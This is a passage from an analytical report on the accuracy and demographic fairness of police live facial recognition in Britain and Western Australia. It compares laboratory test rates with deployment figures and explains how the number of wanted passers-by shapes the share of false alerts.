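Corsight raised the minimum face size the system accepts, both on camera and on the watchlist, and adjusted the program to narrow the difference in identification rates. Essex Police describe the two studies as tests of the algorithm they currently use, but both predate that adjustment. The force still uses Corsight's product and names Apollo 4 as the tested version. The adjusted program might not give the same results, and only a new test would show whether it does.

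Deployments resumed in April 2026. By late July the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false alerts, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. These results do not yet show that the changes worked. Before the pause, the force counted four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces. At that rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, and none 58% of the time.

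## Live face recognition in public places: from test rates to actual alerts

The Metropolitan Police, the largest British user of face recognition, runs its live cameras on software from the Japanese company NEC. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police forces scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. Hardly any of those faces belonged to people the police were looking for, whereas about half the searches in the laboratory tests were mated, meaning the person was in the database. The number of wanted people who walk past therefore affects the results as much as the software does.

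### The street test of NEC's software

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's program on street video from London and Cardiff, taken from its 2022 test of NEC's program for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the earlier test's results for 405 volunteers. Each wore a barcode badge that staff scanned after every walk past the cameras, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

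The volunteers were not on the watchlist the police were using that day, because alerts about them would have disrupted the operation. As in the Corsight test, the laboratory replayed the video later, this time against about 178,000 custody photographs, and scaled down the resulting FPIR to estimate the rate for shorter lists. Each rate is based on about 4,000 passes.

| Threshold | Identification rate | FPIR, 178,000 photographs | Estimate for 10,000 | Estimate for 1,000 |
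|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | about 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |

The two shorter lists are close to the sizes that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used at the time. The laboratory's headline result, in the fourth row, is an identification rate of 89% and one false alert for every 6,000 strangers with a watchlist of 10,000. Earlier versions of the software found 72% of people and falsely flagged one stranger in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000.

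The two rows for 0.60 differ because they use different limits on face quality. Before any comparison, the program discards faces that are too small, too blurred or turned too far away. When the laboratory relaxed these limits for the London video, the program found more of the volunteers, but some of the extra faces were poor images that more easily matched the wrong person.

The 89% is probably higher than the police would achieve with wanted people. The volunteers' portraits were at most a day or two old, while a custody photograph may be years old, and the laboratory had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. The program also did worse in crowds, finding 91% of volunteers when 70 or fewer people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it found 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because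 other people blocked the camera's view of shorter volunteers.

### The threshold where differences appeared

Once there were enough false positives to compare ethnic groups, they were unevenly spread across those groups. This table counts the volunteers whom the program wrongly matched to someone else at least once.

| Threshold | Volunteers falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
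| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the passes but were two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56, a statistically significant imbalance. Mansfield reported the same tendency at 0.58 and recommended 0.60 or above, where the laboratory found no significant difference.

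As with Corsight's program, there are too few errors at the recommended setting to give strong evidence of a difference. White volunteers made 45% of the passes, but none of the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was white. Seven people picked at random from the 405 volunteers would include no white people about one time in 50. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the result. The laboratory also used its still photographs to estimate the FPIR for each group on a list of 10,000 with the same ethnic mix as the Metropolitan Police's arrests. At 0.60 the estimate was about 1 in 4,500 for Asian men, Black men and Black women, and under 1 in 10,000 for everybody else. With a list of 1,000, no group's estimate exceeded 1 in 30,000 even at 0.56.

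At a threshold of 0.60, identification rates ranged from 83% for Black women to 91% for Asian women. The gap between Black women and everyone else had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. POST later summarised the study as showing no difference in performance between population groups. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, is closer to the evidence on live cameras, and says only that the differences are not statistically significant at some settings.

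### One false alert in 10,000, and a third of alerts wrong

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The identification rate is 90% and the FPIR is 0.01%, which gives:

True alerts = 20 × 0.90 = 18

False alerts = 99,980 × 0.0001 ≈ 10

Ten of the 28 alerts were wrong. The police can truthfully report this as one false alert for every 10,000 faces, and a critic can truthfully report that 36% of the alerts were wrong. The police divide the errors by everyone scanned, while the critic divides them by the alerts alone. Passers-by can use the police figure to judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake, and an officer can use the critic's figure to judge how far to trust the next alert.

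The share of alerts that are wrong is:

Share wrong = FPIR × strangers ÷ (FPIR × strangers + identification rate × wanted people)

It depends heavily on how many wanted people pass, which is unrelated to the quality of the software. In the next table, only that number changes.

| Wanted people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 10 | 5% |
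| 20 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 2 | about 2 | 10 | 85% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A police force can therefore reduce the share of wrong alerts by improving the software, or by choosing places where more of the people on its watchlist will turn up. The South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. Better software must account for some of that fall. Bigger watchlists and better-chosen locations could also have contributed, and the percentages alone are not enough to separate these causes.

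Police forces sometimes confuse the error rate per face scanned with the error rate per alert. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, tells the public that in the Metropolitan Police's experience about one in 230,000 "recognitions" is incorrect. That is plausible as a rate per face scanned, but as a rate per recognition, meaning per alert, it would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

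### The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's annual report of October 2025 covers the year from September 2024, when the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The force counted ten of the alerts as false, which is 0.5% of the alerts and 0.0003% of the faces scanned. The deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

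Ten false alerts is far fewer than the laboratory test would predict. POST gives the force's threshold as 0.6. At that setting and with a watchlist of 10,000, multiplying the laboratory FPIR by three million faces gives about 500 false alerts. The force may have used a higher threshold for some of the year, or its operators may have dismissed obviously wrong alerts without recording them as false. London's crowds also include a larger share of white people than the volunteer group, but that could explain only a small part of the fiftyfold gap.

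Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were from Black ethnic backgrounds. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, and false alerts were random, eight or more of the ten would be Black about one time in 18, which is not significant by the usual standard. If 30% were, it would happen about one time in 600. In the 2021 census, no London borough was more than 30% Black. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* reports that more than half of the force's 2024 deployments were in areas with higher-than-average Black populations, but that would still leave the Black share of passers-by well below half.

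The sample is small, but the imbalance is too large to be due to chance unless the crowds were very unlike London's population. It does not show that the software is at fault, because a watchlist with many Black men on it would produce more false alerts for Black men even if the software confused every group equally often. To separate these causes, the force would have to publish the make-up of its watchlists and estimate the make-up of the crowds. The crowd estimate has to come from a separate count, because the force does not keep the faces of people who cause no alert.

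None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. After an earlier false alert, however, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them several identity documents. He took the force to court.

### The people nobody counts

The Metropolitan Police cannot calculate an identification rate from its figures, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras. If the software found 89% of them, as in the laboratory's test, the year's 2,067 true alerts imply about 250 misses. If it found half, as Corsight's software did with the volunteers in Chelmsford, they imply about 2,000.

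Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the watchlist size, the number of faces seen and the number of alerts for each deployment, with separate counts of alerts that proved true, proved false or were never confirmed either way. It has no column for people on the watchlist whom the software missed. On two days in October 2025, cameras in the suburb of Sale scanned 10,814 faces against watchlists of about 2,900 people and raised no alerts. The register doesn't show whether nobody on the watchlists passed the cameras or the software missed those who did.

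False positives are easier to count because each one produces an alert, and an officer who checks it usually finds out whether the match was wrong. Even so, the laboratory did not rely on such checks when it replayed its video. The program also matched members of the real crowd to custody photographs, and Mansfield disregarded all of those matches because no one could tell which were correct.

Planted volunteers avoid the problem because a barcode log records each time one of them passes, giving the tester a count that a normal deployment lacks. Police forces can do the same on a small scale with their own staff. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) mentions a "Blue Watchlist to test system performance", presumably of officers who walk past the cameras. Such a test would measure performance only on cooperative people with good photographs on the list,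 whereas someone avoiding arrest may wear a hat or look at the ground. But it would reveal a badly placed camera. In the Cardiff test, heat disabled the cameras and staff hurriedly installed a replacement. Only the volunteers' low identification rate showed that the new camera was recording smaller faces at worse angles. The laboratory then adjusted the face detection settings and recovered the earlier accuracy.

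### London's stations and Western Australia

Two trials in 2026 used NEC's software and gave opposite impressions of it. British Transport Police set up cameras in London railway stations in February. Western Australia Police ran theirs from marked vehicles between 22 June and 31 October, and modelled the trial on British practice, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). The table compares both trials with the Metropolitan Police's annual figures and its pilot in Croydon, south London, which used cameras fixed to lampposts.

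| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | almost 500,000 | over 170 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | under 1% |
| London stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
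| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |

The number of Croydon alerts is inferred from the more than 170 arrests reported in the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The single false alert there comes from Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, which cites the force. Croydon and the stations had about the same number of faces and one false alert each, but that was the stations' only alert, while nearly all of Croydon's alerts were correct.

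*Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) reported that the trial cost about £321,000 for 18 deployments and that no arrest resulted directly from an alert. The force said it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). That threshold was 0.64. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 0.60 with the same face detection settings lowered the identification rate from 85% to 79%, so the threshold alone cannot explain why the cameras found nobody.

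The watchlist is a more likely reason. British Transport Police limited it to people of interest to the force and used only its own custody photographs. During the same deployments, officers arrested four people wanted by other forces, whom the cameras could not have identified because they were not on the list. Officers also made 13 arrests for other offences, none of which came from an alert.

The result is weak evidence about the identification rate, because it is consistent with both a high rate and a low one. If the software found 79% of the people it should have, the chance of missing two in a row would be about 4%, so probably no more than one or two people on the list passed. If it found only 20% of people in crowded stations, the chance of missing twelve in a row would be about 7%, so a dozen could have passed unnoticed.

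The trial provides somewhat more information about false alerts, which were clearly rare, although one alert is not enough to establish a rate. In June, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported one false alert in 330,000 faces. By the end of July, that was still the only false alert, in 500,000 faces. A single false alert, affecting one person, cannot show demographic differences. British Transport Police has since extended the trial to November and to the Underground (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026). More deployments will add little information unless the watchlist changes or volunteers take part.

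The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and approached, and ten people found for a welfare check. Its error rate of 0.00065% is the nine incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The nine errors are 3.1% of the 292 alerts, or one in 32. The arrests, sex offenders, welfare checks and errors add up to 287. If these categories do not overlap and the other five alerts were also wrong, 4.8% of the alerts were wrong.

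The false-alert rate is roughly what the laboratory's test predicts at a fairly strict threshold. The watchlist held about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Scaled to that size, the test's results predict about 90 false alerts in 1.38 million faces at a threshold of 0.60 and about 15 at 0.62. The force describes its threshold only as "conservative". The nine false alerts would fit a threshold of 0.62 or slightly higher, if the software version and counting method were the same as in the test.

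Like the Metropolitan Police, the force cannot say how many wanted people it missed, and the number is hard to estimate from its own figures. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras raised 15 alerts in 223,749 faces, or one in 15,000, compared with about one in 4,200 at the other locations. The show may have drawn fewer people on the list. Dense crowds may also have hidden some of them, but crowding lowered the identification rate by only a few points in the laboratory's test, far too little to explain a difference of more than threefold.

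The force has published no demographic breakdown of the nine false alerts. After three months, when there had been eight false alerts in 905,117 faces, the police linked the errors to darker skin tones, poor lighting and poor reference photographs, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), which draws on a Yahoo News Australia report. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine false alerts had led to an interaction with the person, and that nobody had been arrested or had complained.

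Nine false alerts are too few to measure a rate for each group, but they could still reveal a large imbalance. If a group made up a tenth of the crowd, four or more of the nine would come from it by chance less than one time in 100. This comparison requires an estimate of the crowd's makeup. The laboratory's staff estimated the size of the London and Cardiff crowds by counting people in one minute of every half hour of video, and a force could count by apparent sex, age and ethnicity in the same way, with some error. Western Australia's system deletes the faces of people who cause no alert, so staff would have to count on the spot. British Transport Police keeps the video from its cameras for 31 days, long enough to count the crowd from samples and to replay the footage at lower thresholds, which would produce more false alerts to compare.
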